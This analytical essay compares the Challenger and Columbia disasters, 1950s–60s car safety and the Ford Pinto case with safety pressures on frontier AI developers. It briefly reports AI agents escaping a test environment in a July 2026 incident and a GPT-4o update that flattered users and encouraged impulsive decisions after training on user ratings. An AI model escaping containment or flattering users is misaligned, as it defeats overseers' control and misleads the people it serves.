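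| Chance of loss on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 11.7% | 5% | over 99.9% |

The first 24 flights gave NASA little reason to prefer its managers' estimate to the engineers', because 24 safe flights would have been unsurprising under either. NASA would have needed 299 safe flights to rule out a risk of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. The shuttle's final record fits the engineers' estimate far better, although the risk changed because NASA redesigned the joint after the accident.

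NASA could have made a better estimate before the crash. The official responsible for range safety had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. NASA replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman thought that careful inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. He also argued that a system with a substantial risk usually shows trouble before it fails, as the O-rings had.

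### Drift or calculation?

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance from this history in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, managers followed NASA's procedures, recorded each instance of damage and found a technical reason to accept it, until flying with burned O-rings seemed normal. She argues that they did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, as an amoral calculator would. The standard example of an amoral calculator is Ford, for its handling of the Pinto.

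Comparing the consequences of a delay with those of an accident supports Vaughan's account. On the first call that evening, Thiokol suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon. A manager who believed there was a 13% chance of losing the shuttle would have waited, even if he cared only about his career. Mulloy faced more than an afternoon's delay, because a 53°F limit would have affected later flights too. But even a delay until April would have harmed NASA far less than the accident, which grounded the shuttle for 32 months.

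However, this account can seem to excuse the managers. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that these managers failed to prevent a predictable accident. They had also heard the engineers' objections only hours before the launch. Normalization might explain why Marshall's managers found those objections unconvincing, but not why they kept them from their superiors.

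Thiokol's reversal also seems more calculated than NASA's confidence. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer", but Lund and Mason remembered the discussion as a rational review of the engineering facts.

Both explanations can be partly right. Vaughan's account explains how people came to believe the launch was safe, but a sincere belief can still be negligent if the person had good reason to doubt it. A manager who has already persuaded himself that the risk is small also finds it easier to please a customer.

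### Columbia

The shuttle programme later made a similar mistake. On many flights, foam insulation had broken off the external fuel tank and hit the shuttle. These strikes violated the design requirements, but NASA had come to see them mainly as a maintenance problem. In January 2003, a piece of foam hit Columbia's left wing during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members.

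The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified a culture of accepting damage from foam strikes, as well as pressure from a deadline. NASA was committed to launching an important section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. The board found that this date had influenced many decisions before the flight and might have subtly affected how managers responded to foam strikes. Vaughan wrote most of the board's chapter comparing Challenger and Columbia, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the chapter's use of her theory doesn't independently confirm it. But the strikes and NASA's repeated acceptance of them are well documented.

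### Does a safe record mislead AI developers?

Barkett and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI risk the same kind of drift. In their view, developers treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, so each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They consider the danger greater than at NASA because production pressure, false assurance, poor internal communication and weak outside oversight all occur at once, in companies little more than a decade old.

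Their evidence that this is already happening is thin. They cite a 2021 survey of general-purpose AI models for the claim that quiet releases lower the standard for the next model, but the survey can't show what developers did after it was published. They cite four works on AI races and strategy, three of them published before 2019, for the claim that people arguing for caution now bear the burden of proof. These sources support the idea that such a shift could happen, but they don't record actual decisions like the one made during the Thiokol conference call.

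The accounts of former employees are more relevant. Barkett and colleagues point to three people who left OpenAI, Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, and say that several departing researchers have described standards slipping as release after release caused no visible harm. But people who resign in protest may not be typical, and the paper only proposes a systematic study of their testimony. It also cites OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which AI agents escaped from a test environment. This shows that containment failed, but not that the company had become used to such failures.

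Drift is also harder to identify in AI. Thiokol's engineers knew that the rings were not supposed to burn, and they could measure how much rubber was missing. AI has few such settled standards. Barkett and colleagues worry that practices an older industry would recognise as unsafe may become normal in a new one. That is plausible, but without an agreed standard it is difficult to show that a developer has drifted.

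#### Each new model is a different system

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety in AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA's 24 earlier flights used broadly the same design, but a new AI model may have different abilities and weaknesses from its predecessor, so the older model's record may not apply to it. If the new model is also more capable, it may be outside the range of past experience, as Challenger was at 31°F.

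According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper that applies lessons from past disasters to AI, Boeing made a similar error with the 737 MAX. The company argued to regulators that the good record of MCAS on a military tanker was sufficient evidence that it was safe on the airliner, even though the airliner's version was much less forgiving.

AI developers have a statistical advantage over NASA because people use each model so many times. If a million conversations pass without a particular kind of harm, the earlier calculation puts its rate below about 3 in a million. That is useful evidence about everyday faults, provided the developer would have noticed them. But a rate just below that limit could still mean almost 3,000 cases in a billion conversations. The million conversations may also include no attempt by a skilled attacker, and they cannot show how the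 next model will behave.

Developers can reply that they don't rely on their past record. They run new evaluations for each major model and publish many of the results in system cards. Directly testing whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, gives much better evidence than the fact that nobody used the previous model to make one. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the major developers employ substantial safety teams.

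How much such a test adds depends partly on the standard for passing. If a developer sets a limit in advance and holds every model to it, the safe release of earlier models is irrelevant. A developer that asks only whether a model is more dangerous than those already in use is again relying on their safety record. OpenAI partly relied on this kind of comparison when it argued that GPT-4.1 needed no separate system card because it was not a frontier model.

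Kroll and colleagues add that evaluations usually test a model as a component, whereas accidents often arise from how components and people interact. A model that is safe in a test may behave differently when a company connects it to other software and its staff start relying on it. The developer also has to act on the results. Thiokol, for example, had reported its tests on cold rubber almost eight months before Challenger's launch.

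## When buyers do not pay for safety: American cars from 1955 to 1966

The space shuttle had one dominant customer, the US government, but American carmakers sold to millions of people, who could in principle have rewarded a safer car by buying it. Ford tried to sell its 1956 models partly on their safety, which no carmaker had attempted on that scale before. Chevrolet outsold Ford, and many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

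### Ford's safety campaign

In the early 1950s, researchers at Cornell University studied police and medical reports on car crashes and found that being thrown out of a car more than doubled a person's risk of significant injury, although many drivers believed that being "thrown clear" would save them. Ford then compared 81 crashed cars with seat belts to 81 similar cars without them. Belts reduced injuries by about 60%, according to *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a study for the federal road safety agency.

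Ford fitted all its 1956 cars with stronger door latches, a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a crash, and a mirror less likely to scatter broken glass. Seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. The company set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety and sent dealers brochures comparing crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets. General Motors (GM), which owned Chevrolet, had said it would not offer belts but reversed that decision in late 1955, and for a few months competition was making American cars safer.

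Chevrolet advertised speed instead, with the slogan "the hot one's even hotter", and GM pulled ahead from late December. In January 1956 Ford's senior managers ordered the publicity staff to play down safety. By late summer Ford's advertisements no longer mentioned it, though the cars kept the new equipment.

### Did buyers reject safety?

Writers who think buyers did not pay for safety often cite the estimate in *Iacocca* (Iacocca and Novak, 2011) that about 2% of Ford's 1956 customers ordered seat belts. Lee Iacocca, later Ford's president, was then an assistant sales manager in Philadelphia, where Ford's sales were the worst in the country. He was recalling the figure almost 30 years later.

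Ronan gives a much higher figure, 11.2%, and a Ford press release from November 1956 put it at one buyer in seven. The same release said that 45% of the cars had safety padding, whereas only 4% of buyers had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford had an interest in making its campaign look successful. But Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, told Congress that demand for belts had "far exceeded our expectations". Suppliers used to selling 50 buckles a month could not provide the 1,000 a day that Ford wanted. At that rate, a working year's supply would put two belts in about 125,000 cars, or 8.5% of the division's sales. Ford may not have needed that many all year, but the shortage is hard to explain if only 2% of buyers ordered belts.

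Accounts that put the price of the belts at $27 are also misleading. According to *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, a website about the cars, $27 bought a padded dashboard, padded sun visors and two front belts. The same package cost $18 without belts, so the belts added only $9. However, Ronan reports that Ford charged another $12 to install a pair.

Safety did sell in 1956, but only to a minority of buyers, even if one in seven ordered belts. Demand remained weak into the mid-1960s, when Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that 30% of American cars had belts and that 36% of drivers who had them always wore them. By those figures, only about one car in nine had a driver who always buckled up.

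The campaign did not clearly hurt Ford's sales either. Its market share rose from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Some Ford officials believed the safety campaign helped them sell 200,000 more cars than they had expected. But Iacocca also devised a cheap credit offer that year, which McNamara estimated sold 75,000 extra cars. That is about 1.2% of the industry's output, more than enough to account for Ford's 0.8-point gain in market share.

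Chevrolet's lead has other possible explanations. *Engineering Ethics* (2006) attributes it to a new design and a more powerful V-8 engine. The engine is the less convincing explanation. According to trade figures that Ronan reprints, the standard 1956 Chevrolet had 170 horsepower, or 205 with an optional kit, while the Ford had 200. But GM had restyled the Chevrolet and was advertising its wins in stock-car races, while the Ford looked much as it had in 1955. Even before the campaign began, Ford expected a bad year, and McNamara may have promoted safety partly because he had little else new to sell.

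Ford may also have dropped the campaign for reasons unrelated to its customers. Ralph Nader, a lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, wrote that GM executives had pressed Ford to stop because talk of crashes would put people off cars in general. Iacocca had heard a similar story. Both accounts are second-hand, but if they are right, GM, the biggest firm in the market, was trying to prevent competition on safety.

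#### Who said "safety doesn't sell"?

Carmakers believed that buyers would not pay for safety even before Ford's campaign. In 1949 Nash Motors installed seat belts in 40,000 cars, and a year later it found that only 1,000 had been used. The 1956 Ford then became the industry's standard example of safety failing to sell.

People often attribute the slogan to Iacocca. The Business History Conference says he declared it in 1972, when he was Ford's president. Iacocca called this a distortion. By his account, he had said something like this after the campaign: "I guess safety didn't sell, even though we did our damndest to sell it!"

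He did believe that safety was a poor way to market cars, and in his memoir he gave this as the reason government had to get involved. He had been less welcoming of government involvement while running Ford. He complained to President Nixon in a secretly taped meeting that "safety has really killed all of our business", according to the Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 Quotes*.

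### Why willing buyers may get too little safety

A buyer in a showroom could judge a car's looks and acceleration but not how well it would protect its occupants in a crash. Even buyers who paid for seat belts couldn't tell strong ones from weak ones, so manufacturers had little reason to spend more on making them strong. In 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and 26 failed to meet minimum standards, including belts offered as options on Chevrolets and Pontiacs. A common standard would have helped, but the carmakers' trade association, in which GM had the most influence, opposed a plan by the American Standards Association to write one.

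Buyers also tended to underestimate their own risk. Iacocca thought a typical customer told himself, "My neighbor might, but not me." Others worried that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, though fewer than one in 100 injury-causing accidents involved fire or sinking. People with these beliefs would pay less for a belt than it was worth to them.

Cars injure some people who did not choose them, such as pedestrians and the occupants of other cars. A driver has more reason to pay for a belt that protects himself than for a front end that does less harm to pedestrians. In the testing model, harm to these people is an external cost. That cost explains little about the weak demand for belts, because belts mainly protect the people in the car that has them.

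Moving first was also expensive. Fitting five $5 belts to each of the 1.5 million cars Ford expected to sell would have cost about $37.5 million. If its rivals had not followed, Ford would have had to charge more than they did or accept lower profits. In 1955 the doctor C. Hunter Sheldon argued in the Journal of the American Medical Association that no manufacturer could introduce a complete safety programme alone. He proposed a national body to keep unsafe cars off the market.

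### How Congress changed the rules

The states acted before Congress did. After New York passed a seat belt law, the major carmakers announced that all their 1962 models would have seat belt anchorages. They made front belts standard from January 1964 (Albaum, *Safety Sells*, 2005). Albaum had worked for an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and he does not claim to be neutral.

Annual road deaths rose from about 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in 1965, and that July Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's leaders how much they had spent on safety research the previous year. They first said about $1.2 million, compared with profits of $1.7 billion. GM later insisted that the correct figure was $193 million.

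Nader had helped to plan the hearings. In November 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked GM's Corvair and argued that carmakers neglected the "second collision", when people hit the inside of the car. He wrote that it was easier to redesign cars than to make millions of people drive well.

GM hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in the many lawsuits over the Corvair. They also looked into his personal life, his politics and his attitude towards Jews. When the investigation became public, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee. Albaum thinks the scandal weakened the industry's opposition to new rules.

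President Johnson's original bill would have let the government set standards only if it found after two years that existing ones were inadequate. The carmakers proposed voluntary standards, with an exemption from the laws against collusion. Congress chose a stricter law, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which passed the Senate by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 365 to 0, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022). Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

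The Act required the government to set minimum safety standards for new vehicles and required manufacturers to notify buyers of safety defects. The standards had to specify how a vehicle must perform, which left engineers free to find better or cheaper ways to comply. Because every manufacturer had to meet the standards, a company that fitted the required equipment no longer risked losing customers to a rival that left it out.

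Congress did not need to decide whether safety sold. The Senate committee said it couldn't judge this, but that the industry's belief that safety didn't sell had led carmakers to spend too little on safety engineering. Most cars had no seat belts, but in a Gallup poll in April 1965, 55% of people said the law should require them in new cars and 15% said it should not.

A minimum standard protects only against dangers that regulators have thought to include. The first federal standards did not test whether a car's fuel tank would survive being hit from behind, and the Ford Pinto later became notorious for fuel tanks that failed in such crashes.

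### Did the rules save lives?

In 1966 about 5.5 people died on American roads for every 100 million vehicle miles travelled. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). The newest official estimate is 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, from *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards.

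The Act did not cause all of this fall. The rate had been about 40 in 1907, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), so it had already dropped steeply without federal standards for cars. Roads, medical care and drink-driving laws have also improved since 1966.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he proposed that drivers take more risks when a crash is less likely to hurt them. He said in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt* (2016) that his research assistant had looked for a benefit from the regulations and found none. They concluded that the rules had caused more accidents. On this view, the rules protected people inside cars partly by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

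In *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1977), Leon Robertson objected that Peltzman had combined deaths the rules could affect with deaths they could not, such as motorcyclists' deaths. After correcting for this and removing measures he thought misleading, Robertson found that regulation had saved lives and that pedestrian deaths had not changed. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984), Crandall and Graham did find some riskier driving, but its effect appeared to be much smaller than the protection from the equipment.

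Later evidence on belt use also goes against Peltzman. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied state belt laws and found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated. They found no significant sign that belted drivers were more reckless. Peltzman was probably right that engineers' forecasts can overstate the lives a rule will save, but the evidence does not support his claim that drivers cancelled out the whole benefit.

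### When safety began to sell

GM offered airbags on some of its cars from 1974 to 1976. It had prepared to make 300,000 but sold about 10,000. Iacocca put the cost at $8,000 each. He argued against airbags in his memoir, but in 1988, as head of Chrysler, he launched an advertising campaign for them.

Albaum writes that driver airbags were a strong selling point by the early 1990s. Federal rules also allowed belts that fastened automatically, but buyers preferred airbags because they thought them safer. Customers in Canada, Australia and much of Europe then began asking for airbags too. Regulation and demand reinforced each other, since the rules put the equipment on the road and experience with it persuaded buyers.

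Published crash tests helped buyers compare cars. NHTSA began releasing results in 1979 and introduced star ratings for 1994 models, and manufacturers advertised good scores. In 1997 Euro NCAP, a European testing programme, gave the Rover 100 one star. Sales fell, and Rover stopped making the car within a year, though it was an old design already due for replacement.

### What AI customers pay for

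AI customers already pay for some kinds of safety. A company that uses a model to write software loses money when the model makes mistakes, and can measure them in a trial before buying. A bank has good reason to avoid a supplier that might leak its clients' data. In both cases the buyer would bear much of the loss.

Users may also prefer a product that is worse for them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, to the point of encouraging anger or impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had also trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

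A car buyer in 1956 couldn't test how a car would perform in a crash. These users had tried the model but still missed the problem, because flattery can feel like good service. Public criticism did lead OpenAI to reverse the update quickly.

Making a model less flattering can also annoy customers. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it said flattered users less. Many people complained, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Some who complained missed the older model's warmth or were used to working with it, so they may not have wanted flattery.

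There is little public evidence on whether a reputation for safety wins customers. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety and sells widely to businesses, but those businesses may choose its models because they write code well. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million, less than a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler in public posts. The posts did not prevent the award, though the department had probably settled most of the terms before they appeared, and it made similar awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

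Protection against catastrophe is different, because much of the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. A hospital gains almost nothing if a developer makes it harder for a stranger to use the same model to design a weapon. It may even prefer weaker safeguards if the stronger ones block legitimate medical questions. These safeguards are more like car features that protect pedestrians than like seat belts, which protect the driver.

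Safety ratings would therefore be a weaker remedy for catastrophic AI risk than crash ratings were for cars, because they would mainly tell buyers about a danger to other people. They might still influence insurers, or customers worried about bad publicity. American AI law so far mostly requires disclosure. A minimum standard for all developers, like the one Congress imposed on carmakers, would not depend on what buyers want. But regulators in 1966 could crash a car and measure the forces on a dummy, and nobody yet has an equally dependable test of whether an AI model could cause a catastrophe.

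## Putting a price on a known hazard: the Ford Pinto

Ford began building the Pinto in August 1970, four years after Congress gave the government power to set safety standards for cars. Ford designed the small, cheap car to compete with the Volkswagen Beetle and Japanese imports. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when the car was hit from behind.

The usual account of the case comes from *Pinto Madness*, a 1977 investigation in Mother Jones magazine. Lee Iacocca argued that foreign companies would take the whole American market for small cars unless Ford built one of its own. He insisted that it weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. Carmakers usually took about 43 months to bring a new model from conception to production, but Ford gave the Pinto just under 25. To meet that schedule, Ford began making the factory tools, which took about 18 months, while engineers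 were still developing the car. By the time crash tests showed that the fuel tank was weak, changing the design would have meant redoing expensive tools.

Mother Jones reported that Ford then left the fuel tank unchanged for years because of an internal memo, in which the company's staff valued a human life at $200,000 and concluded that an $11 improvement was not worth making. The magazine estimated that fires in Pintos had killed at least 500 people, and perhaps as many as 900, who would otherwise have escaped serious injury.

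### The memo's arithmetic

Mother Jones also printed the memo's central table in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Ford's staff compared the harm a safety improvement would prevent with the cost of fitting it to 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
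| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Vehicle fires prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **All benefits** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the improvement** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The improvement would have cost almost three times as much as the harm it prevented. The two amounts would have been equal if Ford had valued a life at about $690,000, or if the part had cost just under $4.

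The result also depended on the number of injuries. Ford had assumed one injury for every death, but Andrew McGuire of the Northern California Burn Center told Mother Jones that car fires injured about ten people for every one they killed. With 1,800 injuries as serious as those in the memo, the benefits would rise to $158 million and exceed the cost of the improvement, even with each life valued at $200,000.

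### What the memo was for

In his 1991 article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, the law professor Gary Schwartz challenged the usual account. One of his main corrections was that the memo did not concern the Pinto's tank. The table's heading refers to fuel leaks in a rollover test, which was part of a proposed federal standard. The 12.5 million vehicles in the table represent a year's sales for the whole American industry, at a time when Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year.

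Ford wrote the memo for the regulator, and Mother Jones itself reported that the company had attached it to a letter to the Department of Transportation. The memo's value for a life, $200,725, came from NHTSA, which had set it in 1972, though the magazine says the industry had pressed for such a figure. According to Mother Jones, Ford sent the memo about two years after the Pinto went into production, so it cannot explain why Ford approved the design.

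Ford's staff estimated the loss to society as a whole, as governments routinely do when deciding whether a rule is worth its cost. An amoral calculator would instead have compared the cost of the part with what the company expected to lose in lawsuits and sales. Ford's staff had an obvious interest in the answer, because Ford was using the figures to argue against regulation.

Ford's resistance to a separate rule, Standard 301, mattered more for the Pinto. The company opposed parts of it from 1968, and the rear-collision test did not apply until the 1977 models. In September 1970 Ford's engineers had concluded that the Pinto would have more difficulty complying than any other Ford model, so the rule might have hurt Ford more than its rivals. The standard's benefit is uncertain. NHTSA first estimated that it prevented 400 deaths a year, but later found that it had reduced fires and not deaths.

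### How dangerous was the Pinto?

NHTSA's investigators counted far fewer deaths than the 500 Mother Jones had estimated. Their May 1978 report listed 38 crashes with fires and 26 deaths from fire, according to the Center for Auto Safety, which campaigns for safer cars. Investigators may have missed some cases, but the magazine's estimate is very hard to reconcile with later statistics.

*Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), an article on the ethics of the case, reproduces many of Schwartz's figures. According to one exhibit Schwartz cites, the Pinto had 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million cars on the road. At that rate, two million Pintos would have had about 14 such accidents a year, or 98 in seven years, though fewer than two million were on the road for most of that time. The rate includes accidents in which people were killed by the impact rather than the fire.

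The same exhibit gives an average of 7.3 for small cars and 6.8 for all vehicles. The Pinto did better than Volkswagen's and Datsun's cars and worse than Toyota's. For deaths of all kinds, the Pinto was 8.7% below the average for the smallest class of car in 1975 and 4.7% below in 1976.

The Pinto's record was worse in rear-end collisions with fire, the kind of crash that made it notorious. From 1975 to 1980, its rate of deaths in these crashes was about 22% higher than that of comparable cars, according to an analysis by Ford that Schwartz cites. He warned against reading much into this difference because the comparison group included the Beetle, whose fuel tank was not at the back, and some of the Pintos had the safer design that Ford introduced in 1977.

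Crash test results are also mixed. In 1973 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety ran one car into the back of another at just under 40 miles per hour, and both the Pinto and its American rival, the Chevrolet Vega, leaked fuel. But *Polishing up the Pinto* notes that the Vega had passed other rear-end tests that the Pinto failed.

A buyer who chose a Pinto over another small car therefore took little or no extra risk overall. Choosing a small car over a large one added much more risk, since by the late 1970s the smallest cars had about twice the death rate of full-sized ones.

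### What Ford knew

The strongest evidence against Ford comes from a lawsuit. In May 1972 Lilly Gray's new Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour, setting it on fire. Gray died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981) sets out what the jury heard, though the judges had to resolve every conflict in the evidence in favour of the plaintiffs, who had won at trial.

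Ford had crash-tested prototypes before selling the car. When a moving barrier struck them from behind at 21 miles per hour, the tank slid forward and burst. When a finished Pinto was backed into a fixed barrier at the same speed, a bolt on the axle housing punctured the tank. The car had only 9 or 10 inches of space between the axle and the bumper to absorb a crash.

Engineers knew of inexpensive remedies. A shield between the tank and the axle housing would have cost $2.35, and a nylon bladder inside the tank $5.25 to $8, though Schwartz points out that witnesses disagreed about whether the bladder was practical. For $15.30, Ford could have given the car a stronger rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more space. Trial evidence indicated that these changes together would have protected the tank in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray.

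Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew about the weakness and the cheap remedies and went ahead to save money. His evidence calls for some caution because Ford had terminated his employment. He also told Schwartz that he had been a major source for the Mother Jones article, so the article and the trial are not independent. But his successor confirmed that the test results had gone up the chain of command.

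A company document also shows managers discussing the savings from delay. In April 1971, with the Pinto already on sale, engineers recommended waiting until 1976 to protect the tanks on all the affected models, which would save Ford $10.9 million. They were planning for a federal rule that did not yet exist, and still hoped to find a cheaper way to meet it. The passage that the appeal court reprinted gives only Ford's costs and does not estimate deaths or put a price on them. The famous memo did weigh lives against money, but it did not concern the Pinto's tank.

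Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, use original documents and interviews with people involved to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle. They see the car as a routine product of separate departments working within industry and legal norms. Vaughan's account of Challenger is similar.

This explanation plausibly accounts for how the design was approved, since engineers and managers each approved a part and passed it on to their superiors. It is less convincing about what happened afterwards. By April 1971, senior managers at a meeting had a report on the crash tests and the cost of protecting the tanks. They may have thought the danger was ordinary for a small car, and later statistics partly support that view, but they knew of a specific fault that they could have made less dangerous for a few dollars a car.

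#### Where competition came in

The appeal court agreed that the Pinto was a rush project, in which styling determined the engineering more than usual, including the position of the tank. The documents Schwartz cites suggest that Ford first planned to put the tank above the axle, where it would have been much safer, but found that this interfered with the hatchback version. An engineer told Mother Jones that the real issue was trunk space, because a tank above the axle would have left room for only one set of golf clubs. Ford was competing on visible features such as trunk space at the expense of safety, which buyers couldn't see in the showroom.

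The court found that European and Japanese manufacturers preferred to put the fuel tank above the axle in cars of the Pinto's size, and Ford did so itself in the Capri, which it built in Europe. Ford wanted a small car quickly because of competition from imports, but other companies in the same market sold small cars with better-protected tanks.

### The verdict, the recall and the acquittal

In February 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Gray's family received $559,680. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the reduced sum in 1981. The court found substantial evidence that Ford had acted in "conscious disregard" of the probability of injuring its customers.

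Ford agreed in June 1978 to recall about 1.4 million Pintos and similar Mercury Bobcats, after NHTSA had made an initial finding that the tanks were defective. Dealers fitted a longer filler pipe, a better seal on the fuel cap and a plastic shield in front of the tank. The cars had met the federal standards in force when Ford built them, but the regulator can order a maker to repair a defect even in a car that meets every standard.

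That summer, three teenage girls died in Indiana when their Pinto burst into flames after a vehicle hit it from behind. Prosecutors charged Ford with three counts of reckless homicide. Scholars have called the case a landmark, according to *The pinto legacy* (Becker, Jipson and colleagues, 2000). The law professor Richard Epstein described how Ford got the trial moved to another town because of local prejudice against the company. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980. The verdict did not clear the Pinto's design, because the jury had to decide only whether Ford had been reckless in failing to repair the car or warn its owners in time.

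### What remains of the comparison with AI

Writers on AI repeat a mistake if they say that Ford calculated it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fix the car. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside largely avoid it by relying on competition from imports, the 25-month schedule, the position of the fuel tank and the verdict, all of which hold up reasonably well against Schwartz's criticism. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter is more open to his criticism because it uses the Pinto as an example of corporate indifference, and historians dispute Ford's state of mind more than any other part of the case.

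The corrected story is still useful evidence, but of a more ordinary kind of failure. The Pinto met the standards of its day and was about as safe as its rivals, yet Ford left in a fault that it knew about and could have reduced cheaply. An AI developer could do the same without anyone deciding that money mattered more than lives. Even if its model were no worse than a competitor's and broke no rules, the developer could still have ignored a cheap safeguard.

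### How liability puts a price on risk

The appeal court upheld punitive damages partly because a manufacturer might treat ordinary compensation as a cost of doing business and find it cheaper to pay than to repair a defect. Government fines were too small to change this, since the federal maximum was $800,000 for a related series of offences.

The Pinto figures show that the cost of fixing a hazard can be close to the cost of compensating its victims. The cheapest remedy that Mother Jones found for the tank, a $5.08 rubber bladder, would have cost about $10 million for two million cars, and the better $15.30 package about $31 million. If Ford had paid the families of all 26 known victims what it owed Gray's family, the total would have been about $15 million. On cost alone, that would justify the bladder but not the better package. Burned survivors could add a lot to the total, since Grimshaw's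 compensation was more than four times that of Gray's family. The jury's original punitive award was about four times the cost of the better package.

In the earlier testing model, a firm that loses $50 million for each week of delay stops at a residual hazard of 0.4% if it is liable for all of a $100 billion accident. Several things can weaken this effect of liability:

- **The harm is more than the firm can pay.** A firm with only $10 billion to lose stops at 4%, as before, and larger damages awards do not change that.
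- **Victims cannot prove the cause.** If only a quarter of the harm leads to successful claims, the firm expects to pay $25 billion and stops at 1.6%. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the harm to those who do win, which is one argument for punitive damages.
- **The injury appears years later.** A firm that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $100 billion bill due in 20 years as about $15 billion today, and stops at 2.7%. The managers who took the risk may also have left by then.

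None of these problems weakened the case against Ford much. Ford could afford the damages, the fires broke out immediately, and investigators could examine a punctured tank. If an AI system helped cause a catastrophe, the company responsible might be unable to pay the damages, and the harm might also take time to appear.

Liability can also discourage companies from measuring risk. Two weeks before the Grimshaw case went to the jury, California's highest court ruled in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* that juries could weigh a design's benefits against its dangers. Schwartz thought this standard encouraged manufacturers to make the same comparison, but that many hesitated because juries found the practice unconscionable. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors over a fuel tank fire, after seeing a 1973 memo in which one of its engineers had estimated the cost of fire deaths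 at $2.40 a car. The judge later cut the award by more than $3 billion. Fear of such a verdict can lead a company to make its products safer, but it can also lead the company to stop recording its estimates.

### Is an AI system a product?

American product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof that the manufacturer was careless. Whether this applies to chatbots is less clear, because a court might regard a chatbot as a service or a form of speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old user. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

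Character.AI later settled, so the case did not produce a final answer. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) also reported that courts had refused to let chatbot companies use Section 230, one of the defences OpenAI raised against the Raine family.

Many more cases are coming. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit will probably give other plaintiffs a model and show lawmakers which practices they might ban, whether or not Florida wins. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found that many of the states' claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over social media. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more negligence suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

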